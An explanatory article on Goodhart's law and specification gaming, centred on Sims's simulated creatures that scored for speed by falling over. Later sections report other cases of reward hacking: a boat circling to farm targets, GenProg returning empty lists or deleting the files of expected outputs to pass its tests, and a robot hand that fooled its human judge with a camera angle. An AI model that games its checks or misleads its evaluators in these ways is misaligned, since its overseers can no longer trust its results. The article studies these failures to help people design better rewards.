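# Goodhart's law and misspecified rewards: why an agent bred for speed grows tall and falls over

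## Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone uses it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who coined it in 1975 in a remark about the money supply. Social scientists have since applied it to examination results, hospital statistics and citation counts. In artificial intelligence, it applies to any system optimized for a score. The designer wants some outcome, the true objective, and uses a number to stand in for it, the proxy reward. Training then produces a system that scores well on the proxy but may not achieve the true objective.

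The standard example comes from Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher who in 1994 bred simulated creatures by selecting them for speed. Some reportedly grew tall and gained speed by falling over instead of learning to walk.

### Agent, policy, reward and optimiser

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes Monster Gridworld, a small game built for an experiment at the AI company DeepMind. It is played on a board of squares with apples, shields and monsters. Monsters chase the player, who earns one point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that runs into a shielded player destroys both the shield and itself. The best strategy is therefore to go for shields while there are monsters on the board and for apples once there are none.

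The agent moves around the board and collects points, which are its reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next move based on what is on the board. In this game the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers.

A procedure called the optimiser, rather than a programmer, produces the policy by searching for one that scores well. In reinforcement learning, the optimiser lets the agent play many rounds and adjusts the network so that moves which led to more points become more likely. An evolutionary algorithm, the kind that Sims used, keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a fitness function, and lets the high scorers reproduce with random changes. In both methods, the thoroughness of the search is called optimisation pressure. Comparing a million candidates applies more of it than comparing ten.

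The optimiser and the agent are distinct, and saying that the agent "wants" points conflates them. Shah and colleagues separate the two in their description of training. There is a family of functions f(θ), one for each setting θ of the network's adjustable numbers, and a scoring rule s that rates each function on the training data. Training selects a setting with a high s. Two settings may do equally well on the training data and behave differently elsewhere. Which one training selects depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as its random starting values. Training uses the score to select a setting, but the resulting agent need not contain any representation of the score. We can safely infer only that the agent behaved in ways that scored well during training.

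### Why designers settle for proxies

In Monster Gridworld, scoring points is more or less the whole purpose of the game. Most designers have a goal separate from their scoring rule, and practical reasons for not rewarding that goal directly.

Sometimes an agent achieves the true objective too rarely to learn from it. A chess program that starts with random moves and plays a strong opponent will lose every game. If only wins are rewarded, every early policy scores zero, and the optimiser has no basis for selecting among them. Awarding points for captured pieces solves this problem, but it also allows the program to score well and still lose the game.

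With a language model, the trouble is more often the cost of human judgement. The developer may want answers that a careful reader would approve of, but training requires far more judgements than careful readers can give. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward.

Some objectives are hard to define precisely. Anyone can recognise walking, but it would be very hard to write a formula that gives a high value to every good walk and a low value to everything else. It is much easier to measure the distance a body covers in ten seconds, which takes one line of code. Among animals, that distance is a fair guide to how well they walk, because they mostly cover ground by walking, running or something similar. But an optimiser can also select bodies that move in other ways,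 and for those bodies distance may be a poor guide to walking.

### A footnote about the money supply

Central bankers in the early 1970s tried to control inflation through a proxy that they might be able to manage. Their intermediate target was a monetary aggregate, a running total of cash and certain bank deposits. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post written in Goodhart's first person, recounts that each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income, and so with inflation.

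Goodhart had helped to establish the British relationship. After he joined the Bank of England in 1968, the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people would hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. According to his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), he and his colleague Andrew Crockett found a quite stable relationship, both for a narrow definition of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank made this one of its arguments for abolishing the direct limits on bank lending. It reasoned that if the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, interest rates alone could control the amount of money. The new system began in 1971.

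Over the next two years, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart's equation broke down within a couple of years after he estimated it. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes a large part of it to the change of regime. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such high rates on large deposits that some well-placed borrowers could borrow money and deposit it again, arguably at a profit. This increased £M3 without financing any spending. The equation for M1, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, continued to work.

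Such equations also went wrong in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart made this point in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), a paper on Britain's troubles with the 1971 system. He wrote it for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975.

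This was thin evidence for a law. The blog text describes the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation, and acknowledges that the oil shock and the property boom would have disrupted these relationships anyway. Picking the aggregate with the best record can also lead to disappointment, since part of a good record may be luck. But luck does not explain why the chosen aggregates did worse than the ones nobody had chosen.

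### The wordings, and two neighbours

Goodhart's law, as he and others usually cite it, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In the stronger version in his memoir, a regularity "will collapse" when a government relies on it. Both versions are about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and income.

The law became more general as it spread beyond economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now know in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree, from which an employer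 learns less about a particular student the more everybody expects to get one. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's and more absolute, because it omits his "tend to".

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view of social statistics, in formulations dating back to 1969. He held that the more a number influences decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's footnote does not include this distortion of the process. For example, teachers who drill their pupils for a test make the test a worse measure of learning, and they may also teach worse than they did before the test existed.

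Steven Kerr, a management scholar, published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* in the same year as Goodhart's conference paper. One of his examples is universities that hope for good teaching but promote staff for publications. No one supposes that publications measure teaching, so the reward was wrong from the start, rather than a good measure that failed under pressure. A reward designer can make Kerr's mistake, or can choose a score that matched the objective in every case seen so far but stops matching it under optimisation. Inspecting the reward beforehand has a fair chance of catching Kerr's mistake, but much less chance of catching the second problem, because the mismatch hasn't appeared yet.

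### How far, how fast, and when

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable when it is optimized, but no wording of the law specifies how much optimization a measure can withstand, how quickly it fails or how badly. Later writers have split the law into at least four variants with different causes.

Goodhart later tried, with Hennessy, to calculate the size of the effect in one simple case. Their paper, *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest past data, say from borrowers, and then publishes it. Future applicants want a high prediction and can alter the figures they report. Suppose a figure has weight β in the formula. Altering it by a raises the prediction by βa and costs the applicant ca²/2, where c measures how hard the figure is to fake. The applicant increases a until the cost of a little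 more faking equals the gain, at a = β/c. The prediction is then too high by β²/c.

If the weight is 2 and c is 4, the error is 1. If the figure were ten times as hard to fake, the error would drop to 0.1. Goodhart's law holds in both cases, but the second error might be too small to matter.

In this version of the model every applicant fakes by the same amount, so the applicants stay in the right order and the statistician can repair the formula by subtracting a constant. The applicants still put effort into faking, but they gain nothing by it after the correction. If the effort depends on the percentage by which someone changes a figure, subtracting a constant no longer works, and the statistician has to lower the weights. Both repairs assume that the statistician knows how much effort faking takes. Similarly, the designer of a reward would need to know how easily the optimiser can find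 behaviour that raises the score without advancing the objective, which the designer has usually failed to foresee.

The economic cases also differ from the machine learning ones because banks and loan applicants know about the rule and respond to it. Creatures in an evolutionary algorithm do not respond to the rule. Instead, the optimiser puts pressure on the measure by discarding the low scorers.

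### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well by the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the term reward hacking, usually for the same thing. It results from a misspecification, a difference between what the designer intended and what the designer set up. The fault may be in the reward, as when an agent playing a board game earns points for capturing pieces rather than for winning. It may also be in the environment where the agent earns the reward. If an error in a simulator's physics lets a robot gain speed from nothing, a sensible reward for speed will favour robots that exploit the error.

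An agent can also go wrong when its reward is specified correctly. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and one of their demonstrations was Monster Gridworld. They trained an agent on rounds of 25 steps and then tested it on rounds of 200. Monsters are nearly always on the board during the first 25 steps, so a policy of always preferring shields does well, as does one of preferring them only when monsters are present. Over 200 steps the agent often destroys all the monsters, after which shields are worthless. The agent trained on short rounds kept collecting them, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the full 200 steps. Its behaviour fell somewhere between the two policies, as it did not ignore apples altogether.

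The reward had been correct throughout, given for apples and never for shields. The training data even contained the information needed to tell the two policies apart, but the short rounds included too few situations in which the difference mattered. An agent trained on rounds of 100 steps did encounter boards without monsters, and it played almost exactly like the one trained on rounds of 200.

Shah and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which the system is still capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour fits some other goal. An agent that just gets stuck or moves at random has failed in a more ordinary way. Under their definition, saying that the agent has the goal of collecting shields describes only what it does. The agent need not want shields or represent them as a goal.

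If the designers had awarded a point for every shield, an agent that hoarded shields on an empty board would have looked much the same to an onlooker, but it would have been gaming the specification, and the remedy would have been to change the points. In the actual experiment, more varied training helped, whereas changing the points would not have addressed the problem.

Even an agent that can observe its reward may pursue the wrong goal. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe a case that nobody designed, in which an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as competently, although it could observe the negative reward it was receiving. The quickest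 way to tell goal misgeneralisation, as in this agent, from specification gaming is to check the score as written, which was low for this agent and high for Sims's falling creatures.

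## The original case: simulated creatures that grew tall and fell over

Sims worked at Thinking Machines, a company that built large parallel computers, and wanted to solve a problem in computer animation. An animator who sets the position of every limb has complete control over a figure, but its motion often looks physically wrong. If the animator sets forces instead and uses a physics simulation to compute the motion, the motion looks right, but it is very hard to find forces that make a complicated body walk. Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the forces and to design the body as well. He accepted that he would lose some control, and expected to keep some influence through the fitness function.

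He described the system in two papers in 1994. In the first, for a computer graphics conference, he selected creatures for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. In the second, for researchers in artificial life, creatures competed in pairs for a cube. Both papers discuss falling over, and later accounts have often mixed up the two tasks.

### One set of genes for body and brain

Each creature consists of rigid rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genes form a graph, a set of nodes with connections from one to another. A node holds the dimensions of a block and the type of joint that attaches it to its parent block. A connection specifies the next block's position on the parent, its angle and its scale. The program starts at a root node and follows the connections, adding a block each time. If a node connects to itself, the program repeats the block up to a set limit, which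 produces chains such as tails. If a node has two connections to the same limb, the creature gets two copies of it.

Each node also contains part of the control network, a small circuit of artificial neurons. The program copies the circuit whenever it copies the block, so a creature with four flippers from one node also has four copies of the flipper's circuit. Sensors supply the circuits with joint angles, contacts with surfaces and, in some tasks, the direction of a light. Some neurons do arithmetic or comparisons, some store a value, and some produce a regular wave. The outputs apply forces at the joints, as muscles would.

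Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for stick figures with fixed shapes, so a figure's score could rise only if it moved better. Sims's creatures could also score higher by evolving different shapes, and their genes didn't mark any block as a leg, a head or a body.

A run began with about 300 creatures, usually grown from random graphs. The program discarded any that had too many parts or whose blocks were stuck inside one another. It simulated each of the others for about ten seconds and calculated its fitness. The best fifth, about 60 creatures, survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with fitter parents producing more of them. Of the offspring, 40% were copies of a single parent with random changes, 30% combined the node lists of two parents, and 30% had a branch of one parent grafted onto the other. Sims repeated this for 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100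 generations involved up to 30,000 tests and took around three hours on 32 processors.

On land, the fitness function measured the creature's horizontal speed. Sims called this task walking, by which he meant any way of moving on land. The fitness function did not require legs or sustained movement.

### What Sims and his co-authors reported

Sims discusses falling briefly in the graphics paper. He writes that on land it can be necessary to prevent creatures from "generating high velocities by simply falling over", and then explains how he did it. He does not describe such creatures, mention their height, or state that any creature fell, although he presumably took the precaution because he had seen it happen.

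The fuller account came 24 years later in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes that Sims co-authored with many others. According to the paper, Sims scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movements that would push it along. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid. They fell over at the start of the test, which turned their height into speed, and some then somersaulted, which kept them moving forwards for longer.

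Sims contributed to the later account, so it is first-hand testimony, though it dates from long after the event. Lehman and colleagues also print frames of a tall creature toppling and rolling over, and link to a video of it. Sims's page about his film of the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), mentions a blooper reel of unexpected methods of cheating. It is fairly safe to conclude that tall creatures evolved and fell over. But Lehman and colleagues give no heights or speeds. They also don't report how many runs ended this way, so we can't tell how common the behaviour was.

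### How much speed a fall is worth

A textbook model of a toppling rod gives an idea of the sizes involved. The calculation is idealised and does not come from Sims or his co-authors.

A thin, uniform rod of height h stands upright with its foot hinged to the ground. Its centre of mass is h/2 directly above the foot. When the rod falls flat, its centre of mass ends up on the ground h/2 from the foot, so it has moved h/2 sideways. Over a test of T seconds, its average horizontal speed is h/(2T). In a 10-second test, a 1-metre rod averages 0.05 metres per second, while a 20-metre rod averages 1 metre per second, which is not much slower than a person walks.

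The rod moves much faster than this in the middle of its fall. When it has tilted by an angle θ from the vertical, its centre of mass has dropped by (h/2)(1 − cos θ), and the potential energy it has lost has gone into rotation. The moment of inertia of a rod of mass m about its foot is mh²/3, so setting the two energies equal gives an angular speed ω with

ω² = 3g(1 − cos θ)/h,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The horizontal speed of the centre of mass is (h/2)ω cos θ. It is greatest when cos θ = 2/3, at a tilt of about 48 degrees, where it equals √(gh)/3.

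A perfectly vertical rod would never fall, so the time to land depends on the initial tilt. The last column of the table assumes a tilt of one degree.

| Height of rod | Average speed over 10 s | Peak horizontal speed | Time to land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.05 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.4 s |
| 5 m | 0.25 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 3.1 s |
| 20 m | 1 m/s | 4.7 m/s | 6.1 s |

If a fitness function averages speed over the whole test, doubling the rod's height doubles its score, until the rod is so tall that it is still falling when the test ends. For a tilt of one degree, this happens at a little over 50 metres.

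In the second half of the fall, the hinge holds the rod back and the centre of mass loses the horizontal speed it had gained. A creature has no hinge at its foot, so if the foot slides forwards or the creature rolls over on landing, it keeps some of that speed and travels further than h/2. This is presumably why somersaults raised the score.

### Why height was easier to find than a gait

Most of the random creatures in a first generation would go nowhere. Because the algorithm compares creatures only with one another, a creature that tips over and averages 5 centimetres per second could be among the best fifth. Its offspring would then score higher the taller they were. Height is also easy to change, since it can depend on a single number in the genes, the length of one block. Sims's program scaled random changes to a number's current value, so long blocks changed by more than short ones.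 If each descendant were 10% taller than its parent, a line of creatures would go from 1 metre to 20 metres in 32 generations, well within the length of a run.

The rigidity Lehman and colleagues mention probably helped too. A tall body with loose joints folds up under its own weight and lands close to where it stood, whereas a stiff one swings over in an arc. The genes could specify rigid joints as one of several joint types.

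A gait requires much more, because the creature has to repeat a movement that pushes it forwards at the right moment. Thomas Miconi and Alastair Channon, computer scientists at the University of Birmingham, rebuilt Sims's system and watched gaits appear. *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution* describes 15 of their runs, with populations of 500. The runs typically began with low scores, while the creatures moved their joints as far as they would go and then stopped. Scores climbed only once some creature had a limb that swung back and forth. In one run this never happened, and in another it happened very late. The neurons in this version were simpler than Sims's and did not include ready-made wave generators, so a rhythm was probably easier to find in his system. Even so, there was no gradual path to a rhythm, as there was from a short rod to a tall one.

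Miconi and Channon also found that a population tends to settle on one type of creature early in a run and then only refine it. Sims noted that his interbreeding populations often became uniform. A population that had settled on falling would therefore contain few creatures from which a walker could evolve.

Size was a handicap for walkers. Sims limited each muscle's strength in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks it joined, while a block's mass depended on its volume. A creature twice as large in every direction was therefore eight times as heavy but only four times as strong, so it had half the strength for its weight. The same rule applies to real animals. This handicap did not affect creatures that fell, because gravity moved them, and the formulas for the toppling rod include neither strength nor mass.

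### Changing the start or changing the score

Sims's remedy in the walking task was to make the creatures fall before the test began. The program first ran the simulation without friction and with the muscles switched off until the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum height, and then started measuring speed. A pole would therefore start the test flat on the ground, with no height left to turn into speed. Because a frictionless floor doesn't push a body sideways, the creature's centre of mass drops straight down and it carries no speed from the fall into the test.

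The remedy changed the creatures' starting state and left the fitness function alone. Sims then obtained creatures that pulled themselves along like inchworms, walked with lizard-like gaits, hopped, or just wagged an appendage in the air and rocked forwards. He counted these as successes, although several look nothing like walking, so he apparently wanted movement that a creature could power itself and keep up.

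Letting a creature settle before the test does not rule out every fall, because a stable position is not always the lowest one possible. A tower on a broad base would stay upright as it settled, and a limb could still push it over once the test had started. Sims does not report any walkers that did this, but he took an additional precaution in the second paper, where falling was worth more.

In that paper, two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. If d₁ and d₂ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature scored

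f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂),

and the second scored the same with the distances swapped. A creature that finished 1 metre away while its opponent was 3 metres away would score 1.5, and the opponent 0.5. The program measured each distance from the nearest point on the creature's surface to the centre of the cube. This made height more valuable than in the walking task. When a pole of height h falls towards the cube, its centre of mass moves only h/2, but its top lands a full h from its foot.

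Sims settled these creatures under gravity too, then placed each one in a starting zone under a plane that sloped upwards away from the cube. Tall creatures did not fit near the plane's low edge, so they had to start further back. If the plane sloped at 45 degrees, for example, an upright pole of height h would have to start at least h behind the low edge. When it fell forwards, its top would reach no further than that edge, however tall it was. With a steeper plane, taller poles would still have some advantage.

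Sims claimed only that the sloping plane "helps prevent" the strategy. Some creatures in his results reached out while falling forwards and landed on top of the cube. The overall winner instead batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other, quickly enough to beat most of its rivals.

Miconi and Channon instead changed the score to measure how far a creature travelled in one direction, starting an eighth of the way through the test. The delay was meant to penalise creatures that scored by being long and falling over. Their tests lasted 100 simulated seconds, so the first 12.5 did not count. A rod with a tilt of one degree would land within that time unless it was more than about 80 metres tall. The long test would have reduced the value of falling anyway. By the formula h/(2T), a 20-metre rod that averages 1 metre per second over 10 seconds averages only 0.1 over 100 seconds,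 while a creature that walks steadily keeps the same average. Sims used a similar idea in his swimming task, where speed near the end of the test counted for more, so that a single push at the start would be worth less than continued swimming.

Ignoring the first eighth of the test also leaves a loophole, because a creature could stand still for that time and then topple. The successful creatures that Miconi and Channon describe instead crawled, undulated like snakes or bounced along. But both this rule and Sims's changes to the start addressed a particular trick that the designers already knew about, and neither made the score a measure of walking.

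### How two tasks became one story

A common online version of the story combines the two papers. In it, Sims wanted creatures that would walk or crawl to a target, got tall ones that reached the target by falling over, and solved the problem by making taller creatures start further away. The tall creatures that Lehman and colleagues describe come from the walking task, which had no target and rewarded only speed. The target and the starting distance come from the contest for the cube. Moving the starting point back could not have worked in the walking task, because a fall produces the same speed wherever it starts.

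An academic account from 1999 keeps the tasks separate but changes other details. According to this account, very tall creatures evolved in the contest and won by falling on the cube, whereas Sims wrote only that his starting zones helped to prevent this. The account also has him using both a formula that took height into account and a limit on how tall creatures could grow. Sims actually described the sloping plane, which removed some of the benefit of being tall without limiting height.

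These differences affect what the case illustrates. A creature that falls on a target has reached it, which might satisfy a designer who only wanted it to get there. In the walking task, a creature that has fallen over can't fall again to keep moving. It scored well because the test was short, and it would have been useless to an animator who needed it to cross a landscape.

### When the physics was wrong

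The falling creatures obeyed the laws of physics, so the fault was in how Sims had set up and scored the test. In other runs, creatures scored well because of errors in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe swimmers that moved unrealistically fast by rapidly twitching small body parts. At first, Sims's simulator calculated motion by the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and assumes that velocities and forces stay constant during each step. This is accurate enough for slow movements, but with fast ones the errors can accumulate and add energy that has no physical source.

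A weight on a spring is the simplest example. If it oscillates with angular frequency ω and each step lasts Δt, the basic Euler method multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, although the true energy is constant. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that oscillates once a second gains about 0.4% per step, and one that oscillates ten times a second gains about 39%. A simulated body is more complicated, but the example shows why errors of this kind would favour fast twitching over slow paddling.

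Sims's published system used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and shortens the steps when necessary. He warned in both papers that evolving creatures will "inevitably" exploit bugs that create energy, even rounding errors, and called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe another bug that appeared when he selected for jumping. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, a collision-handling error threw it into the air.

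### Jumpers that did not jump

A score can also fail again after someone repairs it. This happened to Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague, who works on methods for evolving a robot's body and controller together. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) proposed a method that starts from minimal structures and protects new designs from competition while they develop. Lehman and colleagues recount that he built on Sims's work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible.

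His first score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of mass reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. If mass is evenly spread, the jumper's centre of mass starts at 7.5 centimetres and reaches 14.5 at the top of the jump. A motionless tower 29 centimetres tall has its centre of mass at that same height, so any taller tower scores higher than the jumper without moving.

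Krčah then changed the score to the height reached during the test by the block that had started closest to the ground. This still rewarded jumping, which lifts a creature's feet off the ground, but a tower that stood still would gain nothing from its height.

Some of the creatures that evolved under the new score were extremely tall, and their jumps appeared to be nearly ten times as high. Each had a head made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. The foot had been the lowest block at the start, so its height counted as the height of the jump. If "ten times" refers to the earlier jumps of 7 centimetres, the foot rose almost 70 centimetres, and turning a pole of about that length upside down would be enough to raise it that far.

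Sims had scored jumping slightly differently, by the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, an upside-down pole scores almost nothing, since its head is on the ground. Sims's score and Krčah's would then differ only when a creature turns over, because otherwise the foot remains the lowest part. The creatures in Krčah's first experiments either jumped or stood still, so they would have given him little reason to prefer one score to the other.

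Krčah could not tell from the scores alone that something was wrong, since a very successful experiment would also have produced a tenfold improvement. He found out what the creatures were doing when he watched them.

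## Other recorded cases, and what anecdotes can prove

Sims used an evolutionary algorithm, so his falling creatures might be peculiar to that kind of search. The nearest comparison is Ha (2018), *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, in which simulated walkers learned both their body dimensions and their policies by reinforcement learning.

### A walker that learned its own legs

In most reinforcement learning tasks, the body is fixed and training changes only the policy. Ha took two standard simulated bodies and made their dimensions adjustable too. One was a head on two legs, which had to cross randomly generated ground within a time limit without falling over. Its policy was a network with about 2,800 adjustable numbers, and Ha added eight more for the length and width of each of the four leg parts. The other body, called the Ant, had four legs and 36 adjustable dimensions.

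For each number, the optimiser keeps a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In every round it draws 192 candidates at random from these distributions, lets each candidate attempt the task 16 times, and records its average score R. A candidate that drew the value w for some number contributes

R(w − μ)/σ²

to the adjustment of that number's mean. The optimiser averages the contributions of all the candidates, multiplies the average by a small step size and adds the result to μ. It adjusts σ by a similar rule.

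Suppose leg length has a mean of 34 and a standard deviation of 2, and there are only two candidates. One has legs of length 36 and scores 300, and the other has legs of length 32 and scores 100. Their contributions are 150 and −50, which average 50. With a step size of 0.01, the mean rises to 34.5, so the next candidates will tend to have slightly longer legs. The same rule applies to network weights.

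Ha kept every body dimension within 75% of its original value, so a leg part that started 34 units long could end up between 8.5 and 59.5. He ran each experiment ten times, and the table gives the mean score, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Task | Original body | Learned body |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,139 (2,693 to 3,447) | 5,267 (4,427 to 6,098) |
| Two legs, easy ground | 345 (343 to 347) | 354 (352 to 359) |
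| Two legs, hard ground | 300 (279 to 313) | 326 (292 to 335) |

In the first two tasks, the worst run with a learned body beat the best run with the original one. On the hard ground, which has obstacles and pits, the two bodies' ranges of results overlap. In the hard-ground run he describes in detail, the walker with adjustable legs solved the task in about 12 hours of computing, compared with 40 for the original body.

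The learned bodies still moved on their legs, which were mostly longer and thinner than the originals. On easy ground, the walker in his detailed example hopped along as if on springs. But several dimensions ended up at or near their limits. In that example, all four leg widths shrank to a quarter of the original, the smallest value allowed. Six of the Ant's twelve leg parts grew to between 168% and 174% of their original length, and the maximum was 175%. The optimiser would probably have gone further without the limits, and we can't infer from good results within them whether bodies outside them would still have walked.

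Ha warns that a search over all possible bodies can easily produce unrealistic or unusable designs that exploit the simulator, and that his own method may do the same without the 75% limit. The project's website has a section of "bloopers" from runs without that limit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes exploits from this work as closely related to Sims's falling creatures.

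The limit makes falling much less rewarding. In the toppling-rod model, the distance gained from a fall is proportional to height, so a body that can grow by at most 75% can gain at most 75% more ground by falling. But the limit also excludes good designs that look nothing like the original. Ha acknowledges that his method can only adjust an existing body, while Sims's could invent new ones.

His method is also closer to Sims's than the name "reinforcement learning" suggests. It draws a population of candidates and shifts towards the high scorers, and he notes its connection to evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms. Cases that differ more from Sims's, in both task and optimiser, are therefore better evidence that the problem is general.

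### Targets that come back

*AI Finds A Way* is a collection of 26 stories from across machine learning, and a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues. It includes the best-known case in reinforcement learning. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

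The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

Suppose the course has 30 targets of equal value, and each 10-second lap of the lagoon hits three of them. After 100 seconds, the circling boat has as many points as a boat that has hit every target on the course once. A boat that finishes the race stops scoring, but the circling boat keeps scoring until the game ends. A longer test would have reduced the advantage of falling for Sims's creatures, but it increases the advantage of circling.

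Agents learned a similar trick in a set of small battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded them for damaging enemy units and their shields, but one of the game's armies has shields that regenerate. Dharna and colleagues, citing one of the designers, report that the agents learned to let these shields recover and then damage them again instead of destroying the units. In both games, the designers rewarded an event that normally accompanies progress, and the agents could repeat that event without making progress.

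### A judge with one camera

Because a written score is so easy to exploit, a designer might ask a person to judge the behaviour instead. Researchers at OpenAI tried this in 2017. A person occasionally watched two short video clips of an agent and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward from these choices and trained the agent on it.

One task was to grasp an object with a robot hand. The person saw the scene from a single camera angle, and the agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

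A flat picture gives little information about depth. A hand that lines up with the object horizontally and vertically can look right even if it is at the wrong distance from the camera. Lining up a hand is also much easier than closing it around something. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that helped people estimate depth.

Dharna and colleagues describe this as an agent tricking its evaluator. The person was misled, but the agent did not need any representation of the person or any intention to mislead. Clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object would have won more comparisons, and training made the behaviour in winning clips more common. The same process would have taught the agent to grasp if the person could have told real grasps from apparent ones.

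### A test that an empty list passes

GenProg repairs faulty computer programs with an evolutionary algorithm. The user supplies a set of tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues report that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that was supposed to sort lists of numbers but sometimes failed. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg altered the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the tests.

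The test required each number in the output to be no larger than the next one. An empty list has no neighbouring numbers, so it cannot break this rule. But a sorting program must also return the same numbers it received. Given 3, 1, 2, the outputs "1, 2, 3", "1, 1, 1", "7" and an empty list all pass the test for order, but only "1, 2, 3" meets both requirements. A human programmer fixing a sorting program wouldn't think of throwing the numbers away, so whoever wrote the tests had little reason to check for it.

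A designer can write down the whole requirement for sorting in two lines, but nobody has a second line that would complete the definition of walking. Adding the missing check for sorting would rule out the empty list and every other output that loses or adds numbers. A program could still pass every test and fail on other lists, but the gap between the score and the objective would be much smaller.

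In other GenProg experiments, the fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score, although the programs were still broken. In another project, researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

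### Walking without feet

A common test task in robotics is to make a simulated humanoid move forwards as fast as possible. The simulation usually ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the cutoff, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, fall, and then thrash on the ground, collecting penalties for wasted energy. The optimiser scores each action by the reward that follows it, so these penalties would count against the good steps.

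Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the cutoff to see what would happen. They wanted as many different gaits as possible. Their algorithm, published in 2024, explored gaits according to the proportion of time each foot spent on the ground, and they assumed this could not be zero for both feet. According to the account they gave Dharna and colleagues, the agent immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air, and its feet hardly ever touched the ground.

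Besides saving time, the cutoff had therefore excluded every way of moving that isn't upright, which supplied part of the definition of walking that the reward for speed left out. A similar cutoff would have been difficult to use in Sims's experiment. A designer who knows the robot's body can choose a sensible minimum height for its torso, but Sims's creatures had no fixed shape, and a minimum height would have eliminated his inchworms.

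It is debatable whether the humanoid failed. Batra and colleagues wanted variety, and their algorithm's targets included a gait with almost no foot contact. Lehman and colleagues describe a very similar case with a six-legged robot. The search looked for the fastest gait at every combination of foot contacts, and in the zero-contact solution the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. They class this as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. Dharna and colleagues put the humanoid in their chapter on reward hacking, even though Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to write both collections. The two cases are classed differently mainly because of how the editors interpreted what the researchers wanted.

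### Is the fault in the reward or in the environment?

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the misspecification lies in the reward or in the environment. A reward is flawed if an agent can score well through behaviour that the scoring rules allow but that doesn't serve the underlying goal, as in CoastRunners. The usual remedy is to change what earns points. An environment is under-constrained if the reward is reasonable but a bug or a missing rule lets the agent earn it without doing the task. In GenProg, for example, it was reasonable to reward programs for matching the correct output, but they should not have been able to delete the files that contained it. The usual remedy in such cases is to change the environment.

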